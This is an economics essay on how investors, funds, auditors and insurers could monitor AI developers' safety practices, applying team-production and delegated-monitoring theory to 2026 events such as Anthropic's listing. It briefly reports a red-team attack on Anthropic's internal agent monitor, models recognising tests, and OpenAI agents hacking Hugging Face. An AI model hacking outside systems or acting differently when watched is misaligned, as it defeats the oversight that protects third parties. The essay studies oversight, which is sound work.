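# Delegated monitoring of AI developers' safety practices by investors and intermediaries

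## The parties, the safety work and the hidden-action problem

In delegated monitoring, many people who depend on someone's conduct rely on one intermediary to watch it. Shareholders who cannot inspect a company's ledgers rely on an auditor, and depositors rely on their bank to monitor borrowers. The same arrangement could cover the safety practices of AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors in these companies do not see how carefully they test, contain and secure what they build. The people whom a failure would hurt see even less, and many of them have no dealings with the company. A lead investor, a fund, an auditor, a licensed verifier or an insurer might monitor the developer on everyone else's behalf and be accountable for failing to do so.

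Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the company had raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering gave many more people a financial stake in the company's safety practices. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still can't tell from a list of risks how hard the company works to prevent them.

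### Principals, agents and hidden action

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal. The agent is the party who does the work and knows more about it. A homeowner who wants a new bathroom is a principal, and the builder she hires is her agent. Hidden action is effort or care that the principal cannot observe, such as whether the builder sealed the wall before he tiled over it. Hidden information is a fact that the agent knows and the principal does not, for example that the builder has never fitted a shower before. External harm falls on people outside the bargain, such as the owner of the flat below when the wall leaks through the ceiling.

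Sealing the wall takes the builder a day, and he collects the same fee either way. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard. The homeowner can pay a surveyor to inspect the work (a monitoring cost), the builder can buy a guarantee to reassure her (a bonding cost), and some walls will leak anyway (the residual loss).

Results can be a poor guide to an agent's effort when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one 3%. An investor who thinks it equally likely that she has funded either kind, and then sees a year without a disaster, should raise her confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to about 50.5%. Ten such years would raise it only to 55%. She would learn far more from a disaster, but too late to be of use. Smaller incidents happen more often and provide more information, though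 outsiders often learn of them from the developer itself. So an investor who wants to know whether a developer is careful has to look at its safety work.

### What the safety work consists of

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes dozens of methods for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI models. The practices that matter most for a monitor fall into six groups.

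| Practice | One instance | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Checking before release whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Results that the developer chooses to print in a "system card", the document that accompanies a release |
| Safeguards | Filters that block harmful requests and answers | A good deal for public models, since anyone can try to get round the filters; very little for models in internal use |
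| Containment | A sandbox, meaning a closed environment that keeps a model under test away from outside systems | Almost nothing until it fails |
| Security | Encryption, and access controls that involve several people, in the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42 | The written undertaking, but not whether staff keep to it |
| Incident reporting | OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models | What the developer discloses or a victim notices |
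| Rules for halting work | OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model at the "Critical" risk level until its safeguards meet a set standard | The rule, but not the judgement whether a model has reached that level |

Outsiders can read a great deal about what developers intend to do, but compliance is harder to check. Anthropic publishes its full *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July and has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, no standardised external audits, and no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

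Outside testers do not close this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them query a model through an external interface. They learn how the model responds, but little about how the company supervises the copies that its own staff use, what permissions those copies hold, or who reads the alarms. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported the view of two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is testimony without a count, but an outsider with access only to the public product could neither confirm nor refute it.

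Access to a developer's internal systems makes a difference to what a monitor can find. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had one staff member attack part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks. In the textbook hidden-action problem, the agent knows what it has done, as a builder knows whether he sealed a wall, but this finding suggests that a developer may not know how well its own safeguards work. A monitor may therefore have to discover facts that the developer could not have disclosed even if it wished to. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in a draft prospectus reviewed by Reuters, which said that models may recognise when they are being tested and that this limits the company's ability to assess their safety.

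Spending on safety is also hard for investors to observe. In the same draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had separately announced that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. An investor cannot tell from this whether the week was typical or what Anthropic counted as safety. Even a reliable figure would not show whether the safety work was adequate, since a company can spend heavily on the wrong tests.

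Developers also hold hidden information. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. They also treat harm to third parties as a market failure, because companies have less reason to pay to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a developer's accounts do not include the harm to a person whose face appears in an AI-generated intimate image.

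### From the saver to the model

Money reaches a developer through several intermediaries. A saver pays into a pension fund, the pension fund puts money into an investment fund, and the investment fund buys a share of the developer, which builds and runs the AI model. Each party in this chain is the principal of the next.

Each party normally watches only the next one in the chain. The saver watches the pension fund, mostly by reading an annual statement and trusting the fund's trustees. The trustees watch the investment fund through its reports and the terms of its mandate. The investment fund watches the developer using whatever legal rights it has negotiated. The developer watches the model using automated monitors that flag suspicious behaviour and staff who review the flags.

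New York City's pension funds show how small each beneficiary's stake in an AI developer can be when it is held through an intermediary. The funds provide benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August 2026, of which about $7 million had exposure to Anthropic before it listed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. That is about nine dollars a member, too little to give a teacher or firefighter a reason to study containment procedures.

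The exposure can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it. The city's funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, so they would buy Anthropic automatically once it joined the index. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general raised the same concern about OpenAI, writing in a letter that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" once the company went public and entered pooled investment vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). An index fund that must hold a careless developer's shares can only try to influence the company as a shareholder.

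A chain of this kind also appears in research on AI systems that hand tasks to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an AI agent A that delegates to B, which passes part of the task to C. A may be unable to watch C directly and instead monitors B's ability to monitor C. A pension scheme is in A's position towards a developer and likewise needs some reason to trust the intermediary. But in delegated monitoring by investors, the agent is the company, and the question is how carefully its managers and staff do their work. Much writing on principals and agents in AI instead treats the model as the agent and is about how its makers can get it to do what they intend. A developer could be diligent and still produce a model that misbehaves, or be negligent without anything going wrong.

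### Who could watch, and what counts as watching

Several kinds of organization could act as intermediaries. Venture funds invest early and in large amounts, as Altimeter Capital did at Anthropic. Cloud companies that invest in developers, such as Google and Microsoft, have the technical staff to understand a developer's systems, but they may also be its suppliers and competitors. Pension and index funds hold small stakes in many companies and can vote their shares or write to management. Auditors check a company's conduct against a written standard, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. Licensed verifiers would be private organizations that a state permits to certify developers against safety standards. Insurers would pay for some of the damage and could charge a careless developer more or refuse to insure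 it. Rating firms would publish safety grades, much as credit-rating firms grade bonds.

These bodies would do different kinds of work. Monitoring for hidden action means gathering information on the developer's safety practices while the work goes on, with some power to act on the findings. Screening happens before an investment and deals mainly with hidden information. The homeowner who asks for her builder's references is screening him, but she still does not know what he will do behind the tiles. Certification states whether a developer met a standard on a certain date. A monitor can use it as evidence, but it goes out of date quickly when a developer changes its models every few months, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least quarterly.

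Delegated monitoring differs from government supervision, in which bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work on site under statute and no investor has to appoint them. It also differs from monitoring an AI model's outputs, for example with a filter that catches harmful answers, because that checks the model rather than the company. A long run of harmless answers is weak evidence about whether the company has secured its files or contained a more capable system that it is testing internally.

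### Two kinds of diligence

Angelo Calvello, who runs a consultancy and is a trustee of a police pension fund, argues in a 2026 opinion column for Institutional Investor that investors are not asking about this work. If he is right, the case for a new arrangement is stronger. He distinguishes two subjects that investors tend to conflate. "Responsible AI" diligence covers bias, explainability, data privacy, accountability, the displacement of workers, and whether a company uses its systems fairly and lawfully. Diligence on frontier safety would cover whether the most capable systems behave as intended under stress, and whether their developer would notice if they did not. Calvello writes that investors have frameworks and working groups for responsible AI, while diligence on frontier safety is "almost entirely absent".

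Calvello draws an analogy with how pension funds and other asset owners already handle risks they cannot see. They demand audited accounts and covenants (contract terms that a borrower must keep) from those they lend to, and they examine the stress tests and kill switches of funds that trade by computer model. He wants them to ask fund managers similar questions about AI: who outside the company can verify that its controls hold, how fast the fund would learn that one had failed, and whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and has ever used it. He thinks failing to ask may breach fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act with care for one's beneficiaries.

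Calvello's claim that diligence on frontier safety is "almost entirely absent" is opinion, as he counts no funds and cites no survey. There are also exceptions. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had addressed its safety and security problems. The pension adviser Hymans Robertson discussed the Hugging Face incident and its meaning for pension schemes in Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*. Other evidence supports Calvello. The shareholder group SOC Investment Group acknowledges on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that AI may pose existential risks, but in the proposals it describes filing at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it asks what revenue their AI spending has produced. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, judges that few investors have worked out their beliefs about AI and that fewer have written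 them down, although seven companies tied to AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index. This is also one practitioner's impression. Such diligence seems to be rare, but "almost entirely absent" may be a little strong.

The analogy to loan covenants is weaker than the claim. A loan covenant works because both sides can tell when the borrower has broken it. The debt ratio passes a set limit, and an independent accountant can confirm the figure. Calvello himself observes that there is no equivalent of an audited financial statement for a model's behaviour under stress, and that no standard covenant covers a system that acts against its developer's intentions. Asset owners could start asking his questions now, but most would have no way to tell a good answer from a merely confident one.

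### A fund with a tenth of a developer

In a simple case, an investment fund holds 10% of a developer on behalf of 100 pension schemes with equal shares in the fund, so each scheme has an indirect stake of 0.1% in the developer. Other investors own the remaining 90%. The schemes' trustees know about pensions and can read the developer's published framework, but they cannot judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was hard or whether a sandbox would contain the model. The fund could hire people who can, and unlike the schemes, it meets the developer's managers. The people an accident would injure have no contract with the fund, the schemes or the developer.

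Hidden action now occurs twice. The fund cannot fully observe how much care the developer chooses to take over safety, and the schemes cannot fully observe how carefully the fund chooses to monitor the developer. Trustees who cannot assess a containment test are also badly placed to tell whether their fund manager ever asked to see one.

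## Team production: why joint work calls for a monitor

The fund's difficulty begins inside the developer, where several teams produce the model together. Some make it more capable, while others test it, guard its files or build its filters, and customers pay one price for the result. If the people who test for dangerous abilities do half of what they should, the model may still ship on time and sell just as well. Economists have studied such joint work since the 1970s, and their theory explains why it calls for a monitor, who the monitor should be and what powers she needs.

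### The monitor who keeps what is left

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz set out the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In their simplest case, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh the load, but no one can tell from the weight how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz call this team production, in which several people combine resources that belong to different owners and the product is not a sum of parts that each person made separately. How much one man's extra effort adds depends on how hard the other is lifting.

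If the two men split the payment equally, a man who eases off gets all of the extra rest but bears only half of the lost earnings. His partner has the same incentive, so both ease off and end up worse off than if they had both worked hard. Alchian and Demsetz call this shirking.

Someone could prevent the men's shirking by watching them work, estimating what each contributed and setting their pay to match, which Alchian and Demsetz call metering. But a monitor can shirk too. Alchian and Demsetz propose paying the workers agreed wages and letting the monitor keep whatever remains, which makes her the residual claimant. Suppose the two men earn 100 each and the load brings in 260, leaving the monitor 60. If closer watching raises the takings to 280, she keeps 80. If she stops watching and the takings fall, she bears the loss, so nobody has to watch her.

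Alchian and Demsetz give this monitor five rights, which together make her the owner of what they call the classical firm:

- to keep the residual;
- to observe how the members of the team work;
- to be the one party with whom every member has a contract;
- to change who belongs to the team;
- to sell these rights.

Each right supports the others. A monitor who sees a team member shirking needs the power to cut his pay or replace him, and the central contract lets her do so without renegotiating with everyone else. The right to sell gives her a reason to care about improvements whose benefits will come only after she has left.

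The members of a team may want a monitor even though she will discipline them. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) retells an example from the economist Steven Cheung. In China before communism, labourers hired themselves out in teams to pull boats upriver, and agreed to hire someone to whip any of them who slowed down.

Alchian and Demsetz recognised that watching works better for some jobs than for others. A foreman can easily see whether a docker is lifting, but he learns little from watching a lawyer at her desk, and to direct her in detail he would have to prepare much of the case himself. They therefore expected professional teams to rely more on profit sharing. Reading a model's answers for signs of deception is more like the lawyer's work than the docker's. Blair and Stout object more broadly that Alchian and Demsetz assumed the monitor could detect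 shirking, when the difficulty of detecting it is the central problem in principal-agent theory.

### Why no division of the proceeds is enough

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström asked whether a well-designed contract could replace the monitor when total output is visible but effort is not.

Take a developer that consists of a capabilities team and a safety team. If they put in efforts a₁ and a₂, the company earns a₁ + a₂, because customers pay more for a model that is both able and safe. Effort costs each team a²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The surplus is what the company earns less what the effort costs:

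a₁ + a₂ − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2

It is largest when both efforts are 1. The company then earns 2, the effort costs 1/2 for each team, and the surplus is 1. (These efforts simply add up, unlike those of the men with the cargo. Holmström's result applies to both cases, because it requires only that the contract can't depend on anything except the total.)

If each team instead receives half of the earnings, an extra unit of effort by the safety team still adds 1 to the total but brings the team only 1/2, so it stops at an effort of 1/2. The capabilities team does the same. The company earns 1, the effort costs each team 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If the capabilities team takes 80%, it exerts an effort of 0.8, the safety team exerts 0.2, and the surplus falls to 0.66. The loss also grows with the number of teams. Ten such teams with equal shares would each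 exert an effort of 0.1 and produce a surplus of 0.95, when 5 was possible.

Holmström proved that replacing fixed percentages with bonuses for reaching a target or fines for missing it does not help as long as the contract always pays out exactly what the team produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the gaps in Holmström's proof. He assumes that output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, with diminishing returns and no element of luck, and that each person values every dollar equally and dislikes effort more the harder he works. A sharing rule gives person i the amount sᵢ(x) when output is x, and these amounts always add up to x. A set of efforts is an equilibrium if nobody gains by changing only his own effort. The theorem is that if the efficient efforts are all above zero and the team has at least two members, no sharing rule makes those efforts an equilibrium.

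There is a quick argument for it. Efficiency requires each member to work until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to output. A self-interested member will work that hard only if he receives all of the last pound he adds. Every member would therefore have to receive all of the last pound, but there is only one pound to share. Border labels this a "fake proof" because it works only for rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, which excludes a bonus that disappears when the team narrowly misses its target. The full proof covers such rules too and, slightly shortened, has four steps.

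1. Suppose that some rule does make the efficient efforts an equilibrium, with output x*. Pick a small shortfall ε. Each person i could cause it alone by working a little less, which would save him effort worth cᵢ(ε).
2. Only output is visible, so nobody can tell who caused the shortfall, and the rule must deter everyone at once. Each person's pay must therefore fall by at least what he would save: sᵢ(x*) − sᵢ(x* − ε) ≥ cᵢ(ε).
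3. Add these up over all n members. Pay always equals output, so total pay falls by exactly ε. Hence ε ≥ c₁(ε) + … + cₙ(ε).
4. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs exactly what it adds to output. For a very small shortfall, each cᵢ(ε) is therefore almost equal to ε, and the sum is almost nε. With two or more members, nε is greater than ε, which contradicts step 3.

Suppose the safety team cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9. Output falls by 0.1, to 1.9, and the team saves 0.095. To deter this, the contract must take at least 0.095 from the safety team whenever output is 1.9. It must take at least as much from the capabilities team, since that team could have caused the same shortfall. The penalties total at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1, so at least 0.09 must go to someone outside the two teams.

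Holmström's theorem is about people who are indifferent to risk, and sharing can fail less badly among people who aren't. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that if members dislike risk strongly enough, or have enough wealth to lose, a contract can achieve efficient effort and still pay out everything. After a shortfall, a lottery picks one member as a scapegoat, who pays a penalty that the others share. A "massacre" contract, in which everyone pays except one randomly chosen member who receives the total, works in more cases. A developer would struggle to hire researchers on these terms.

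### An outsider who gains from failure

Holmström's own remedy was to bring in a third party who takes the money that the team forfeits. Economists call this person a budget breaker, because the team's pay no longer has to equal its output. Suppose the contract pays each of the two teams 0.9 if output reaches 2, and nothing if it falls short. The outsider keeps the rest. If the capabilities team works at full effort, the safety team can do the same and come out 0.4 ahead, or it can slack and receive nothing. Full effort is now an equilibrium, and the outsider collects 0.2. (So is no effort at all, since neither team would reach the target alone at a cost worth paying.)

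The outsider makes the threat believable. Rasmusen points out that if output came to 1.9, the teams would want to cancel the contract and share the money. An outsider with a claim to the 1.9 would refuse. The lecture notes *moral hazard* suggest that creditors could be the outsider. The firm promises them a fixed repayment, and if it can't pay, they take everything it has produced. In the example the promised repayment would be 0.2, but an ordinary lender who is owed 0.2 could not keep the other 1.7, so the analogy with debt is loose.

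The outsider earns 0.2 when the teams succeed but 1.9 when they just miss, so she could bribe the safety team to ease off and gain 1.7 before paying the bribe. The team would lose 0.9 in pay and save effort worth 0.095, so any bribe above 0.805 would persuade it. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this danger can make the arrangement lose its credibility. They used it to explain why firms spend a lot on supervisors when a budget breaker would in theory cost almost nothing.

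Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied by working out when the third party could cheat and designing a payment scheme that removes the temptation. Blair and Stout describe a different safeguard, giving the budget breaker no control over the team's work. Rasmusen's lotteries need no outsider. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes another solution, in which people who work together repeatedly can sustain bonuses because each side wants the relationship to continue.

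Eswaran and Kotwal's objection still seems to hold, despite these replies, in one respect that matters for AI developers. A single investor could not safely be both a budget breaker, who must have no influence over the work, and Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, who is useful because she has a great deal of influence over it. Anyone who profits from a developer's failures, for example by betting on a fall in its share price, should not also influence how the developer tests its models.

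Group penalties also depend on knowing whether the team met its target. In the example, everyone can see whether output is 2 or 1.9. Nobody can observe a developer's level of safety this way, and a penalty imposed only after a disaster might fall on a team that had been careful but unlucky.

### A board above the team

Blair and Stout drew a different lesson from Holmström. They argue that shareholders are members of the team, along with executives, employees and sometimes creditors or the local community, because they all put something into the company that they can't easily take out. The budget breaker is then the corporation itself, a legal entity that owns the assets and holds the returns until it pays them out.

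The argument starts from a model by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales. Two researchers want to develop a drug, and each must invest years that will be worthless if the project fails. If one of them controls the profits, the other will fear exploitation and hold back. If they share control, they may waste the gains on haggling. If they fix their shares in advance, both will shirk. Even the researcher in control may find it easier to sell the venture than to do her part. Rajan and Zingales suggest that both could do better by handing control to a third person, who invests nothing, takes a nominal share, and can divide the proceeds or dismiss either of them.

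In a listed company, Blair and Stout assign this role to the board of directors, which they call a mediating hierarchy. Directors seldom need to settle disputes, because the prospect of their doing so discourages the worst behaviour. Even a board that wasted half the gains from joint work might be better than an owner with whom nobody else dared to invest.

A safety researcher at a developer fits this account well. She may have spent years learning internal tools that no other company uses, and she loses that investment if managers disband her team to speed up a release. An independent board could protect her and so encourage people like her to join.

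The usual objection is that directors answer to shareholders in practice. Only shareholders elect them, and many scholars argue that pressure from product markets, capital markets and possible takeovers keeps directors focused on the share price even where the law does not. Blair and Stout reply that a listed company's existing board usually controls nominations, and that courts rarely overrule directors except for self-dealing. They regard the shareholders' vote as little more than a "thumb on the scale" against the influence of managers.

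This reply establishes that directors are free to protect a safety team, but it gives less reason to expect that they will. Blair and Stout concede this, and rely on directors' wish to keep their jobs, their concern for their reputations, and social norms of trust to motivate them. A director who also holds shares has a financial reason to prefer the early release. Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, judges the theory favourably and describes it as combining the idea that corporations face market constraints with the idea that they must remain independent of markets to produce well. A developer that is short of money and racing its rivals may find it hard to meet those constraints and remain independent.

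Blair and Stout also limit the theory mainly to public companies with widely dispersed shareholders. They treat a listed company as private if one shareholder or a small group effectively controls it. *Team Production in Business Organizations* (1999) introduced a symposium that extended the analysis to private companies and venture capital firms. But a board that answers to a founder is poorly placed to mediate between the founder and everyone else. Some AI companies have unusual boards and trusts that are meant to be more independent.

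Even a perfectly neutral board could ignore the people whom an accident would injure. Directors try to satisfy each group, such as safety researchers, because its members might otherwise leave and break up the team. Potential accident victims have invested nothing in the company and have nothing to withdraw, so directors can ignore them without losing anyone they need.

### How well the theory fits AI safety

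The theory applies to a developer's safety work if the teams' output is inseparable, their effort is hidden, and the person who keeps the residual bears the result.

Each team's contribution to a model's safety is largely inseparable from the others'. The capabilities team decides what a model can do, and so how much the safety team has to contain. If a model causes no harm, nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the testers, the filters, or a training choice made months earlier. A developer can count the tests that a team ran or the flaws that it found, but these counts only measure activity. Investigators can sometimes trace an incident to a single cause, such as a badly configured sandbox, but they can only work on the failures that come to light.

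Effort is also hidden, though less from colleagues than from outsiders. A manager inside the developer can read the code and the test logs, and can ask an engineer why nobody responded to an alarm. But like a foreman supervising a lawyer, she may need to repeat much of an evaluation to know whether it was any good. Staff also know things that she doesn't. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* gives the example of the cyclist Mark Cavendish, who complained that his managers made the team ride for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong. A safety team may similarly be the first to know that a model is not ready, and a bonus for releasing it on schedule gives the team a reason to keep quiet.

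The assumption about the residual is the weak one. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor is diligent because any shirking she misses reduces her own income. But much of the harm from careless safety work would fall on people outside the firm, without reducing the monitor's income.

Changing one assumption in the example of the two teams illustrates this. Suppose that a unit of safety effort still creates value of 1, but the developer receives only 0.2 of it, through lawsuits avoided and customers retained. The other 0.8 goes to strangers, who are spared harm. These figures are invented, and the true proportion would vary greatly between kinds of accident. Suppose also that the developer has an ideal monitor, an owner who sees everything and keeps the whole residual.

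| | Capabilities effort | Safety effort | Surplus, counting strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team takes half the earnings, with no monitor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| An owner who sees everything | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Efficient for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The owner ends the shirking in both teams, and safety effort doubles, but only to 0.2, because more would reduce her profit. Her profit is 0.52, and it would fall to 0.20 if she insisted on a safety effort of 1. The low safety effort is not due to poor monitoring, and better information would not lead her to demand more.

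Such an owner may even use her powers against safety work. A researcher who delays a release for another month of tests may look to her much like a docker who is resting, since both cost her money and bring in little that she can see. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, she has the right to replace the researcher.

The problem is less severe for some safety practices than for others. If thieves copy a model's files, the developer loses an asset it spent heavily to build, so its owners have good reason to pay for security. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers and the owners can lose no more than they invested. Team production theory therefore supports investor monitoring more strongly for security than for tests of dangerous abilities.

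### Monitor or supplier of capital

Alchian and Demsetz did not think that most shareholders were monitors. They argued that if every shareholder took part in a large company's decisions, many would not bother to become well informed, because the others would bear most of the loss from a bad decision. They suggested thinking of shareholders as investors like bondholders but more optimistic about the firm's prospects, and questioned why such investors should have votes at all. A shareholder who dislikes the management can sell. In their account, managers face discipline from rivals who want their jobs, and from the occasional buyer or coalition that gathers enough votes to remove them.

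A fund with 10% of a developer has few of the monitor's five rights. It receives a tenth of the residual. It can observe the staff only if it has negotiated permission. The employees' contracts are with the company, and the fund can't dismiss a negligent head of testing. The chief executive can, and the fund can vote on the directors who appoint the chief executive. The fund can sell its shares, but the buyer gets no more control than the fund had, and the sale doesn't make the model safer. By Alchian and Demsetz's standard, the fund is a supplier of capital more than a monitor. It could become more of a monitor by bargaining for a board seat, the right to inspect, or a veto.

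Even then, the fund would have only a tenth of the owners' combined incentive to use these powers, because it receives only a tenth of the residual. Suppose that a year of expert scrutiny costs the fund $3 million and adds $20 million to the developer's value by preventing an expensive security breach. The owners as a group would gain $17 million, but the fund would receive only $2 million of the benefit and lose $1 million overall. It would do better to leave the work to someone else, as would every other investor with a stake of that size. The owners are themselves a team in Holmström's sense, with the same reason to shirk. The fund manager has even less incentive, because the $2 million would belong to the 100 pension schemes. If she earns an annual fee of 1% of the fund's assets, the gain would raise her fee by about $20,000 a year.

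## Delegated monitoring: when one body should watch for many

The owners could avoid this problem by paying one body to inspect the developer for all of them. Each would pay a small share, and nobody would repeat anyone else's work. But they would depend on a monitor whose diligence they can't see. Economists have studied this arrangement mostly in banking.

### What delegation costs

Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained banks as a way to avoid paying for the same information many times. Suppose a borrower raises money from m lenders, and it costs K to find out how his business is doing. If every lender investigates, they spend mK in total. If each relies on the rest, nobody investigates, and they have to protect themselves with a cruder contract that sometimes destroys a sound business. S is the expected cost of going without monitoring.

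The lenders could instead appoint one monitor and pay K once. They would also bear a delegation cost, D, which is whatever it takes to give the monitor a reason to do the work and to hand over what she owes them. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives the condition under which this pays:

K + D ≤ min[S, mK]

Delegating to one monitor must cost no more than the cheaper alternative, either no monitoring (S) or separate monitoring by every lender (mK). When there are many lenders, mK is so large that only S matters. K is often small as well, so the case for delegation usually depends on the delegation cost, D.

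### Diamond's bank

In an example from Diamond's 1996 article, a borrower, say a shopkeeper, needs $1 million, and 10,000 investors have $100 each. The shop will be worth $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. Only the shopkeeper sees which, and he can keep whatever he doesn't pay out. The investors want an expected return of 5%, or $1.05 million in total. Checking the shop's value would cost each investor $200, twice what each has to invest, or $2 million in total.

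A share of the profits is useless to investors who can't check them, because the shopkeeper will report that there are none. Their best option is to lend for a fixed repayment and close the shop if he pays less. Diamond assumes that a closed shop is worth nothing, so the investors receive money only in the good case, and the shopkeeper must promise $1.05 million ÷ 0.8 = $1.3125 million, an interest rate of 31.25%. In the bad case they destroy a business worth $1 million, so S is 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

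A lender who had spent $200 on a check would know when the shopkeeper really had only $1 million, and could accept that instead of closing the shop. The investors could deposit their money with a banker who does the checking. They can't observe what she learns, or whether she checks at all, so in Diamond's model she promises them a fixed sum and they close the bank if she pays less, just as they would have done with the shopkeeper.

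This achieves nothing with one borrower, because the banker must promise depositors more than $1 million to give them a 5% return, and the bank then fails whenever the shop does badly. Diamond then adds a second borrower, whose results are independent of the first's. The bank takes $2 million in deposits, promises to repay $2.1875 million, and lends to each shop at 18.875%.

| Outcome | Probability | Bank collects | Banker keeps |
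|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops do well | 0.64 | $2,377,500 | $190,000 |
| One does well | 0.32 | $2,188,750 | $1,250 |
| Both do badly | 0.04 | $2,000,000 | Nothing, because the bank fails |

The bank now fails only 4% of the time, so depositors receive an average of 0.96 × $2.1875 million, which is the $2.1 million they require. The small profit in the middle row gives the banker a reason to check. Monitoring earns her something only when exactly one shop does badly, which happens with probability 0.32. Her $1,250 profit in that case is worth an average of 0.32 × $1,250 = $400, which equals the cost of checking both shops.

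The shopkeepers borrow much more cheaply, the investors still expect 5%, and the banker expects to earn $61,000 per loan for a check that costs her $200. Diamond calls the difference of $60,800 a control rent. Competition between bankers can't remove it, because a banker would stop monitoring at a lower interest rate.

D consists of this rent and the expected loss from the bank's own failure. Diamond puts it at $140,800 per borrower, but that figure includes the expected loss for the whole bank (0.04 × $2 million = $80,000). Each borrower's half is $40,000, which makes D $100,800 and K + D $101,000. The shopkeeper's gain confirms the lower figure, since his expected profit rises from $70,000 to $169,000, and the $99,000 increase equals S minus $101,000. Delegation is worthwhile with either figure, because both are well below $200,000.

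Delegation fails the same condition for the fund that owns a tenth of a developer. If each of its 100 pension schemes paid for the $3 million of expert scrutiny, mK would be $300 million, but S, the schemes' total gain, is only $2 million. K alone is more than that, so the schemes should go without a monitor even if their fund manager were perfectly honest and D were zero. If all the developer's owners shared the bill, S would be the full $20 million, and delegation would be worthwhile as long as D was no more than $17 million. The case for a monitor is therefore much stronger when it acts for all the owners than when it acts for a tenth of them.

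### Borrowers that fail together

Diversification lowers D. A bank with hundreds of independent loans can predict fairly accurately how many will default, so it hardly ever fails. The expected loss from its failure and the control rent both shrink towards zero. In the limit, the shopkeepers' expected cost of borrowing would be 5.02%, which is the investors' 5% plus the cost of one check. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediation and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) accordingly says that the bank must be large and diversified.

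All of this requires the loans to fail independently, and Diamond acknowledges that in practice defaults tend to come together. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 would raise the chance that both shops do badly from 4% to 8.8%. The bank would then have to charge about 30.4%, barely below the 31.25% that the shopkeepers could get without it. If the shops always did well or badly together, the second loan would add no protection. Diamond cites the mortgage-backed bonds of 2008 as a case where pooling loans worked poorly because correlation had risen.

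A monitor of AI developers would find it hard to diversify. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their risks are linked. If models can recognise when they are being tested, every developer that relies on similar tests could get misleading results. A serious accident at one company might lead governments to restrict them all. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also have large contracts to provide both OpenAI and Anthropic with cloud computing or chips, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a September 2026 New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A security flaw at one of these suppliers could expose both developers.

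Many large investors already own stakes in both companies. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted at least 95 investors with money in both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They include the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Venture firms used to back a single company in a new field and considered it a conflict of interest to fund a direct competitor. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to invest in both, asked the two chief executives for permission.

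A fund that owns shares in two rival developers can use the same experts to examine both and compare what they find. It also gains little when one developer overtakes the other by skipping tests. But a developer may be reluctant to show its security arrangements to an investor who also talks to its competitor. The fund also has less at stake in preventing an accident. Suppose it owns 10% of each developer, and an accident costs the first one's shareholders $5 billion but earns the second one's shareholders $2 billion as business moves there. The fund loses $500 million on one holding and gains $200 million on the other, for a net loss of $300 million. If it held only the first developer, it would lose the full $500 million.

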